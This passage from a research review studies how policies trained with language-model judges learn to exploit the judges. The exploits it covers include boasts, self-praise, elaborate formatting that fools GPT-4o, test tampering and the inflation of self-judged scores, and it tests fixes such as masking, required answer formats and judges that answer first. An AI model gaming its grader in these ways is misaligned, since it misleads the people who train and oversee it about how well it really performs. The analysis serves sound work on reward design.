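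The fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap, because the judges also had different prompts. The fine-tuned judge saw the question and was told to explain its comparison step by step. The original judge did not see the question and was told to reject nonsensical answers. Removing the question sharply reduced such errors for Zhao and colleagues' judges, so the difference in prompts may account for part of the gap. Running each judge with the other's prompt would settle whether it does.

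The 12 successes are also less independent than they look, because all the runs started from the same three versions of the policy. In addition, planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Six further runs partly address these problems. Each had its own starting policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers picked pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure had either the lower FPR or the lower propensity, and that pattern came first in all six runs.

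*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) supports the role of propensity with a different kind of grader. It turned Countdown into a programming task that a policy could pass by tampering with the tests. Only two of eight models learned to tamper when trained directly. After first being fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, about 1.2% of which happened to cheat, several of the others learned to tamper too, and one 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating in over 96% of its answers. With the cheating solutions removed from the fine-tuning data, the same training left that model's cheating rate near zero.

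The main limitation of the exposure experiment is its narrow scope. It used a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy, patterns that the researchers had planted, and mathematics problems with integer answers. Such an audit can only rank patterns that someone has thought to look for. It does not measure biases in rubric-based grading of open-ended writing, and newer judges may not have these flaws. Of two judges released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone symbol on 85% of problems but almost nothing else, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5% of problems.

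### Why exploitation needed hard questions

Half of the runs with the four main judges used hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and half used easy questions, which it had solved five to seven times. All the exploitation in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* happened on the hard questions. On the easy ones, policies did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4, although the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs was 1.92.

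The GRPO formula accounts for much of this. Let $q$ be the share of a group's eight answers that the judge accepts. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is $q$ and the standard deviation, with seven in the denominator, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

and the same steps give $-\sqrt{7q/\big(8(1-q)\big)}$ for a rejected one.

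| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

Early in training, the judges with exploitable flaws accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard questions and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard questions but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

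The rejected attempts matter as well. A pattern that the judge accepts with probability FPR earns the positive advantage that often and the negative one the rest of the time. Treating $q$ as fixed, the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7}{8}}\;\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. For the boast with an FPR of 61%, this comes to about +0.92 when $q$ is 21% and −0.06 when $q$ is 64%. On a hard question, a genuine attempt succeeds about one time in five and a boast three times in five, so training favours the boast. On an easy question, the genuine attempt does slightly better.

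Scoring patterns by propensity times this average advantage raises the chance of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one from 97.4% to 99.3%, mainly because the easy-question patterns correctly rank lower. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the hard and easy questions came partly from different collections. The difference in acceptance rates persists within a single collection, but the researchers did not train on one collection alone.

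Simply avoiding hard questions would be an expensive remedy, because those are the ones the policy still has to learn.

### When exploitation starts, and what replaces it

In the main runs, the judge had rewarded a pattern between 234 and 804 times before it took hold. If a pattern needs a few hundred rewards to take hold, doubling its exposure should halve the number of steps this takes, and it roughly did. The researchers' fitted line puts the onset at about step $281/x^{1.03}$ for a pattern with exposure $x$. In the earlier example, the boasts would take hold around step 43 and the announced proofs around step 119, if no other pattern took hold first.

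These estimates are loose, with a 90% range from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it. In all six runs with two planted patterns, the onset fell within that range but came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

By the same formula, a pattern with an exposure of 0.5 would need nearly 600 steps, so a 300-step run would end before the pattern appeared. The lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred, 1.92, depends partly on the run length, so exposures below it are not necessarily safe in longer training.

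The first pattern to take hold does not always last. In two of the six two-pattern runs, the policy had tendencies similar to those in the earlier example, but milder. It wrote boasts several times as often as announced proofs, but the judge accepted only 61% of the boasts, compared with 90% of the proofs. Boasts took hold first in both runs. In one run, announced proofs took hold 20 steps later and had replaced the boasts by the end. In the other, the policy had stopped writing announced proofs by then, and the boasts remained.

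The average-advantage formula explains the takeover. At the start, the judge accepts about 21% of all answers, so both patterns are well above average and the more common one is rewarded more often. Once boasts fill most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%. A boast then has almost no advantage, while an announced proof still has an average advantage of about 0.56. Across all the experiments, a second pattern took hold in six runs, and each time the judge had a higher FPR for it than for the first. In a long training run, the pattern that the judge accepts most often can therefore become the most common, provided the policy still writes it occasionally.

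By the same logic, genuine solutions could also return, since the judge accepts nearly all correct answers. But a policy that has stopped attempting hard problems rarely solves one, and even a policy that attempts them is usually wrong.

### What a prohibition can achieve

The natural response to a discovered exploit is to forbid it in the judge prompt. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested an ideal version of this fix, called masking, in four runs. Each repeated an earlier run with one pattern banned, and a program enforced the ban without error. The policy still found something to exploit in all four.

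In two of these runs, the ban covered the pattern with the highest FPR. A different pattern had taken hold the first time, and it took hold again. In the other two, the ban covered the pattern that had taken hold the first time. Exploitation moved to another pattern, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

Before training, the researchers predicted each outcome from the remaining exposures and were right in three of the four cases. Predictions from FPR alone were wrong every time. In the fourth case, the researchers expected the policy to adopt text imitating a system message, which had the highest remaining exposure. The judge accepted this text on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never spread.

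A prohibition can therefore work without being perfect. Training starts to discourage a pattern once the judge's FPR for it falls below the judge's acceptance rate for the policy's other answers. That threshold was roughly 20% on the hard questions in these experiments. It is much lower on questions that the policy almost never gets right. If the judge accepts 2% of ordinary answers, training still favors a pattern that passes 5% of the time. A prohibition that leaves the FPR above the threshold mostly delays the pattern, since halving the FPR roughly doubles the number of steps before the pattern becomes common.

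Telling a judge to reject nonsense may not prevent these errors. Several of the seven judges had a prompt from Huang and colleagues that told them to reject nonsensical answers and gave a random string as the example. Qwen2.5-7B still accepted a lone symbol on 69% of problems and an empty opening phrase on 86%. The same model never accepted gibberish in Huang and colleagues' own tests, so it may have applied the instruction to little beyond the example. The small DeepSeek judge accepted 21% of gibberish, which suggests that some models don't reliably follow such an instruction even for the case it names.

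Another problem with forbidding particular phrases is that others work just as well. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to their opening phrases and tried six of them on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted one of the six for half of the grade-school problems. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, saw a similar pattern when they added a written rule after each exploit of a simulated regulation. Exploitation continued unless the rule repaired the reward itself, although the policy in that study could read the rules.

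A requirement can exclude more bad responses than a prohibition. All 14 families lack a final answer, so requiring every response to state an integer in a marked place would exclude them all, including variants that nobody has listed. For integer problems, a few lines of code could enforce this before responses reach the judge. The experiment did not exclude responses without a marked answer, and instead gave the judge the last 1,000 characters of each.

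*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that the reward collapsed repeatedly in one training environment for AI agents, partly because the language-model judge penalized invalid tool use too lightly. The developers strengthened the checks on whether the agent's actions had run, ended any attempt that contained a malformed tool call and gave it zero reward, and shortened the attempts. Training was then stable for the 100 steps reported, but because they made all three changes at once, it's unclear which mattered most. Checks on form still can't catch a fluent wrong solution that has a plausible number in the right place.

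## The question, the scale and the strictness of the prompt

Code can check the form of an answer, but the judge has to assess its other qualities. Every judge prompt, even a single sentence, therefore specifies a question and a range of verdicts, and implies how strict the judge should be. Small changes to any of these can alter both the verdicts and the training.

### The additive five-point prompt

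In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues used a judge prompt that builds up a score out of five. The response earns one point for each of these criteria:

1. It is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete or partly off topic.
2. It addresses a substantial part of the question but does not completely resolve it.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way, even if it reads like a blog post or a search result.
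4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and is direct, comprehensive, well organized and helpful.
5. It is perfectly tailored to the user's question, with nothing superfluous, and is expert, engaging and insightful.

The judge then justifies its total in up to 100 words and gives the score.

Read literally, the second criterion excludes a response that completely resolves the question, so such a response could never score five. The judge has to treat the criteria as levels, each including the ones below. None of them requires the response to be true. The fifth comes closest because it requires expert knowledge, but a confident, tidy response can look expert when it is wrong.

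Yuan and colleagues had first tried an older prompt that described five similar levels as multiple-choice options. They tested both prompts on a Llama 2 70B model that had learned from 3,200 examples of good answers but had no training as a judge. The judge ordered pairs of responses the way people had 65.1% of the time with the additive prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with the multiple-choice prompt. Ties may explain part of the lower figure, since a tie can't match a human ranking. But the multiple-choice prompt's rank correlation with people was also negative (−0.18, against 0.25 for the additive prompt), so the judge tended to score the response people ranked lower above the one they ranked higher. Yuan and colleagues think the model had difficulty breaking a multiple-choice question into separate aspects of quality.

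This is a large effect for two prompts with nearly the same content, but it comes from one old model. Yuan and colleagues also trained policies only with the additive prompt, and average response length more than doubled over two rounds. People still preferred the later models to the baseline, but the paper left open whether reward hacking could occur.

### What longer instructions add

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared basic and detailed instructions for a judge that chooses between two responses. For summaries, the basic instructions are simply to pick the better one. The detailed instructions define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like the guidelines for human annotators. The researchers also tried asking the judge to reason before choosing. The table shows how often the judge agreed with human preferences on three tasks.

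| Instructions | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Basic, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The detailed instructions helped a little with summaries and hardly at all with dialogue. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because judging a summary is more complex, so there is more to explain in the instructions. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt reduced agreement on summaries to 69.8%.

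Criteria made a bigger difference in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), where judges scored varied tasks from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.666 with human scores when the prompt included criteria and a reference answer. The correlation fell to 0.591 without the criteria and 0.487 without criteria or reference answer. For the weaker Llama 3.1 70B, removing both cut the correlation from 0.641 to 0.346. Describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked at least as well as describing all five. Reasoning made almost no difference when GPT-4o had both the criteria and the reference answer (0.666 with reasoning, 0.664 without), but it helped when both were missing (0.487 against 0.422). So a judge does need a description of what counts as good, but a short one may be enough.

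### The scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. People and models agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale, less on 0 to 100, and least on 0 to 10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the shorter scale did not limit them to fewer distinctions. The best scale varied by task.

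In training, a scale also has to separate the answers in a group, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions. The judge assessed each answer on several criteria, using either true/false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings. They also led to a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge but only three of the eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B. Most of the differences were small.

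GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. The policies apparently gained more from the ratings' extra distinctions than they lost from the errors. Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, perhaps because a weak judge's faulty explanation can lead it to a wrong verdict.

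However, finer scores also give the policy more to exploit. Suppose a judge gives seven answers a 7 and the eighth a 7.5 because it has a neater layout. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the eighth answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, the same as a perfect yes-or-no judge would give the only correct answer in a group of eight. A yes-or-no judge would reward the neater layout only if it changed the verdict.

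Lee and colleagues obtained fine scores without asking the judge for them. Their prompt for direct scoring described only the ends of a 10-point scale, with 1 as awful and 10 as perfect. They then read off the probability $P(i)$ that the judge would write each score $i$ and used

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

as the basis of the reward. A judge torn between 7 and 8, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, gives 7.4. People preferred summaries from the resulting policy to those from the starting model 74% of the time.

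### Three questions about one prediction

A judge comparing two answers may favor one because of its position, an error that scoring them separately avoids. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their smallest judge chose the same position both times in 56% of cases and their largest in 18%. They averaged the verdicts from both orders. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) averaged over two differently worded templates as well.

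The choice of question can also determine whether training works at all. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) tried three rewards for training a model to predict what a computer environment would return after an AI agent's action, such as the output of a terminal command.

- **An open-ended score.** The judge rated the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction. Training converged stably.
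- **A pairwise choice.** The judge saw the real output and decided whether the policy's prediction or one from the initial model was closer to it. Training converged slowly. The reward was only 0 or 1, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible but differed on the surface.
- **A test of realism.** The judge decided whether the prediction could have come from a real environment. Training barely converged, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions.

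The Qwen Team's explanation for the last failure implies that the judge was choosing between the prediction and the real output. If so, a perfect prediction would be identical to the real output and the question would have no right answer, so a perfect policy would be rewarded only about half the time, by chance. The pairwise choice has a milder version of this problem at the start of training, when the policy and the initial model are the same and neither one's predictions are systematically closer to the real output.

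The comparison somewhat unfairly favors the open-ended score, because that reward also included the program's checks. The policy also learned to raise the judge's open-ended score by inserting self-praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or by repeating key terms from the judge prompt.

The researchers made three changes. They used the program's checks for part of the reward, because praise can't influence a program. They had the judge classify the content first and require an exact match wherever the real output was predictable, so praise earned no reward in those cases. They also extracted the prediction from its tags, so the judge never saw the policy's reasoning.

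Tag extraction does not remove praise inside the prediction, and the exact-match rule probably does the most to prevent it. The program's checks may be too weak to prevent it by themselves, because they count for a tenth of the reward and both parts of the reward have a maximum of 25. If the tenth is a simple weight, passing the checks adds 2.5 points, while praise that raises all five ratings by one adds 4.5. The report does not test the three changes separately.

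### Strict and lenient wording

Asking the judge to be strict is an obvious response to false positives. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested how much such wording affects verdicts by having judges assess the same answers under different instructions. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, 1,920 in all, and unit tests determined which were correct. The judges saw only the problem and the program.

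Zhou then used the judge's verdicts to select one program per problem and measured the judge–truth gap on the selected programs. This selection imitates the pressure of training without changing the policy. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap rose from 0.20 with one candidate per problem to 0.588 with 16. The share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

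For three other judges, Zhou compared a strict instruction with a lenient one, again with 16 candidates per problem:

| Judge | Gap, strict | Gap, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

On the same programs, the Llama and Ministral judges went from accepting too few to accepting too many. Zhou attributes the swing to a one-word change in the prompt. The word "lenient" may overstate that change, because the paper elsewhere calls the same instruction "balanced".

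The stricter prompt made Llama accept fewer programs without making it much better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. In a separate check of single answers to these problems, it accepted 10% of correct programs and no wrong ones under the strict prompt, compared with 97% of correct programs and 92% of wrong ones under the balanced prompt. Zhou concludes that this judge has no useful setting for code.

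That seems right for evaluation, but the two settings would fail differently as rewards. If 30% of the policy's programs are correct, the strict judge accepts 3% of all its programs, and all of those are correct. Only about one in five groups of eight programs would contain an accepted one, so learning would be slow but would start in the right direction. The balanced judge accepts about 94% of the programs, but only 31% of those are correct, so its approval carries almost no information. The strict setting is safer at first, though its record of accepting no wrong programs comes from a test on about 200 of them, none produced by a policy optimized against the judge.

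Telling a judge to be strict does not guarantee strict grading, either. Zhou's judge prompt for grade-school mathematics begins "You are a strict educational grader", but Qwen3-4B still accepted 65% of the untrained policy's wrong answers.

### A detailed prompt that failed

The most explicit of the four Countdown prompts was the only one to survive training, which suggests that more detail is safer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an apparent counterexample. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on factual questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one, using the standard grader prompt for SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. The prompt is long, with worked examples of each grade and rules for details such as numerical tolerance, omitted names, hedging and typos.

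Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then the judge's acceptance rate on SimpleQA, which was not in the training data, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. The policy had started to write longer responses with headings, bullet points, bold text and invented "Key context" sections.

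Random variation in the judge's grading doesn't explain this, because when Su graded the same answers five times, at least 95% of them got the same grade every time. Su also asked GPT-4o to reformat the untrained model's answers without changing their content, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The post does not report whether GPT-4o added any correct facts, so part of the rise could reflect better answers.

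*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same template with GPT-4o as a training reward and warned that less capable judges might accept long wrong answers. In Su's run, GPT-4o itself accepted such answers, even though it was given the correct answer.

Su then switched to a judge with a simpler prompt and saw no more hacking in many further runs. The new prompt has five lines, and the judge only has to decide whether the predicted answer means the same as the correct one and reply "correct" or "incorrect". Su also dropped the third grade, for questions not attempted, and lowered the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 0 and the output limit from ten tokens to four. The temperature change is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the old judge was already so consistent, but the effects of the other changes are hard to separate.

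The evidence that the new prompt is safer is also weaker than it looks. One of the 16 earlier runs failed, but four of them trained only on mathematics and never used the old judge prompt, so its failure rate was one in 12. If the new prompt had the same failure rate, 12 runs would all avoid failure 35% of the time, and it would take 35 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Su does not say how many runs used the new prompt. The new judge also evaluates the results, so a gradual exploit could go unnoticed. Grading the old run's hacked answers with the new prompt would test its safety much more directly and take little compute.

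Even so, the case suggests that a longer, more explicit prompt is not always stricter. Each Countdown condition gives the judge another reason to reject an answer, but rules about typos or omitted names mostly list flaws the judge should ignore, which can widen what it accepts. The five-line prompt, though short, is quite explicit about the one comparison that matters.

### Agreement with people and resistance to training

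Most of the studies above rate a judge prompt by how well its verdicts match human labels on a fixed set of answers. That figure is an average. If a share $w_k$ of the answers is of kind $k$, and the judge agrees with people on a fraction $a_k$ of that kind, then

$$\text{agreement} = \sum_k w_k\,a_k$$

The test set fixes the shares $w_k$, but training shifts them towards the kinds the judge rewards. If a kind is missing from the test set, the judge's errors on it don't affect the measured agreement.

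In an invented example, two judges grade a test set of 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and both accept every correct one. The first judge also accepts a random 10% of the wrong answers, so it agrees with the correct labels 95% of the time. Ten of the wrong answers have an elaborate layout. The second judge accepts 90% of those but only 2% of the other wrong answers, so its agreement is 98% and it looks like the better judge. If a policy then trains until 80% of its answers are wrong with the elaborate layout and the other 20% are correct, the second judge's agreement falls to 28%, while the first judge's is still 92%.

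Improving a prompt against labeled examples doesn't solve this problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer for AI agents that raised a judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording the judge scored highly. The optimizer found that weakness without any hint of it in its history. The researchers then revised the prompt of a code-quality judge over six rounds, checking it against expert labels for 54 code repositories, but failed to fix it. One problem was that they had tuned the prompt to a subset of ten cases.

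Agreement with people still matters, because a judge that can't recognize good answers can't train a model to produce them. Lee and colleagues trained one summarizer with labels from the basic prompt and another with labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. The second set of labels agreed with people 1.9 points more often. People preferred the second summarizer's output 59% of the time, or about 55% after a correction for length. But the labels reached the policy through a separate reward model, and the reward model trained on the basic labels agreed with people 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the other, so choosing the reward model with the higher agreement would have meant choosing the one that produced the worse summarizer.

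Selecting among 16 candidates per question, as Zhou did, takes little compute and puts a judge prompt under some pressure before training. This method needs trusted labels, and it can find only the exploits that the policy already writes. It could therefore miss an exploit like the format that Su's policy took 400 training steps to develop.

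## Showing the judge less, or making it answer first

The prompts compared so far differ mainly in what they tell the judge to look for. A designer can also change which text the judge reads, or require the judge to work out its own answer before grading the policy's.

### Text written for the judge

If the judge can read the policy's comments on its own answer, training rewards whatever comments persuade the judge. Biddulph and Carroll built a small example of this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026). The policy writes a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair forms a phrase, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE (from "rock and roll" and "roll the dice"). It then critiques the chain, under instructions to give as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. A language-model grader reads both the chain and the critique. Admitting a flaw can lead the grader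 to reject that link, so the policy gets more reward by overconfidently insisting that every link is valid, despite the instructions.

Biddulph and Carroll looked for such exploits with a prompt optimizer, in which a second model keeps rewriting the policy's instructions to raise the reward, without changing the policy's weights. When the rewritten instructions led to frequent hacking, they usually described the hack in plain English, so a designer can read the exploit and repair the judge prompt before training. For word chains, the suggested repair is to remove the commentary before the grader sees the response. However, the researchers planted the flaws themselves. The optimizer may also miss exploits that are hard to put into words, since in two of the three environments no set of instructions reached as high a reward as reinforcement learning did.

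The answer tags in the Countdown experiment also hid the policy's reasoning from the judge. Whether this helps depends on the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had ten models judge the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The table covers factual questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly only 23% of the time. Its results have been converted to shares of the wrong answers and shares of the correct answers.

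| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | With reasoning | Correct answers rejected: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (self-judge) | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The small judges mostly treated the reasoning as evidence that the answer was right. The larger ones used it to find mistakes, but they also rejected more correct answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, the writing was better, and every judge, large or small, accepted more wrong answers if it could see the reasoning.

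In another test, Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant facts into the reasoning. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, even though everything in the reasoning was true. Fluency therefore affects the verdict, and a policy can become more fluent without becoming more accurate.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide this problem. On grade-school mathematics, showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning as well as the answer raised its agreement with the correct labels from 75% to 95%. Agreement rose because 94% of the answers were right and the judge now accepted 99% of all answers. It accepted 87% of the wrong ones, compared with 40% when it saw only the answer.

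### Sources and reference answers

Some material has to stay in the judge's prompt. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what adding a floor to a house typically costs. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. With the passages in its prompt, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of prices per square foot.

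They found the same effect on a benchmark that tests whether claims follow from a source document. Three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Seeing the source mattered far more than which judge was used, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. On a related set of answers, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it could find with all of it.

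A reference answer helped the judge when a question had one right answer, but it couldn't replace the source article for news summaries. Giving the judge only a correct reference summary was no better than giving it nothing, and showing the reference beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. One likely reason is that two good summaries can include different facts, and a judge that treats the reference as an answer key will mark the differences as errors.

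This suggests a rough rule that the judge should see the requirements the answer must meet, but not the policy's justification for it. Whether to show the question can depend on whether the judge has a reference answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, their judges could still compare a mathematical answer with the reference, and they made far fewer errors. A judge without a reference would need the question to assess the answer at all.

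Feedback from a judge that lacks information it needs can be worse than no feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers to tasks with explicit constraints. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, the share of constraints the system satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. The system only revised individual answers, and its weights did not change, but training on such a judge's verdicts would probably also lead a policy to satisfy fewer constraints.

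### What references add to self-improvement

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested the use of references when training models on general instructions, which have no single right answer. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference response to each of 60,000 instructions, and two small models first learned to imitate these responses. Each model then wrote five new responses per instruction, judged them itself in pairs, and was trained with DPO to prefer the best to the worst.

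One version of the judge prompt included DeepSeek-V3's response as a reference and told the judge to use it to check facts, compare how closely each candidate matched it, and discourage content that went beyond it. The other version had no reference. The scores below come from two standard benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language-model judge compares the policy's responses with GPT-4's.

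| Training | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Self-judging without a reference added 11.6 to 16.3 points, and including a reference added another 2.3 to 5.6. Both models gained substantially on coding and mathematics. Qwen gained less on creative tasks, which fits the finding about news summaries. References from the weaker GPT-4o-mini also helped Llama, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

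How the prompt tells the judge to use a reference seems to matter more than having one. With an older prompt, 11 open models agreed with human preferences 72.3% of the time without a reference and 74.0% with one from GPT-4o. With Shi and colleagues' prompts, agreement was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with a GPT-4o reference and fuller instructions.

None of this shows that references prevent reward hacking. The benchmark scores also come from language-model judges, so a style that appeals to judges in general would count as an improvement. Detecting that requires a true reward that doesn't come from a judge.

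### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

Zhou's main experiment had such a check. Qwen3 models answered questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that each have a single number as the answer. The self-judge's prompt contained the question, the final answer and a short written solution, but no reference. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and DPO trained it on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. A program then compared the policy's answers to 1,319 other questions with the correct ones. Neither the judge nor the policy had access to this comparison.

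For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94. True accuracy stayed near 0.20.

To see how bad this is, take the formula for the judge's average reward from the Countdown example, where $a$ is the policy's accuracy. Subtracting $a$ from it gives the judge–truth gap:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR} - a\cdot(1-\text{TPR})$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap reaches its maximum of $1-a$ when the judge accepts everything, so that FPR and TPR are both 1.

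With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can be at most 0.80. It rose from 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52 to 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74, more than nine tenths of the maximum. Zhou also reports that the judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.06 at the end. Together with the acceptance rate, this implies that the judge accepted about 99% of correct answers and 93% of wrong ones. About 21% of the answers it accepted were correct, barely more than the 20% expected from choosing at random.

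Larger models had the same problem. The next table shows results on an easier subset of 128 test questions, with each model acting as both policy and judge.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap after | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 8B | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
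| 14B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The 14B model has the smallest gap mainly because it has the lowest ceiling. The formula predicts that, for any judge, the room for hacking shrinks as the policy gets better at the task and is greatest on problems the policy usually gets wrong.

To rule out the training method as the cause of the inflated acceptance, Zhou ran a control with the exact-match check as the reward. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the inflation appeared only in runs that trained on the judge's verdicts. The small gain shows how little the policy could learn in this set-up, even with a perfect reward.

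Chance also played a part. In five runs with the same prompt and Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. This somewhat supports the earlier doubt about the Countdown comparison, which may have had only one run per prompt.

### Other judges, and three judges at once

To test whether the 4B policy had merely found a quirk of its own judge, Zhou showed the policy's answers to other models that had supplied no reward. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 57% of those it gave after. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose from 76% to 92%. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the wrong answers given after training.

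Requiring several judges to agree helped only a little. A panel of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted an answer only if all three did. In one run, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 57% for Llama alone. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%, the product of their false-positive rates. Over three runs, it accepted an average of 65%.

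Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. The three judges had enough in common for the policy to learn to satisfy them all.

Training a Qwen policy against only the Llama judge still left a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 for the same-sized Qwen model trained on its own verdicts. A judge from another family therefore provides some protection, but the training still failed, because the policy was right less than a third of the time and looked right far more often.

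### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's ordinary judge prompt told the judge to solve the problem independently. A stronger version told it to work out the answer before scoring and to reject the candidate when uncertain. After the policy had trained against the ordinary prompt, the Qwen3-4B judge accepted 89% of wrong answers with that prompt and still accepted 71.9% with the stronger one on the same test questions.

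Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. The judge could see the candidate throughout, but could accept it only if the two answers matched. The FPR fell to 1.2%, which is about one mistaken acceptance, since the policy got perhaps 90 of the 128 test questions wrong. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 42, but the policy gives 48 with a tidy explanation. A judge that checks the explanation line by line may find each line reasonable and accept the answer. If the judge must first answer the question itself, it will usually write 42 and then reject 48 because the two don't match, however good the explanation looks.

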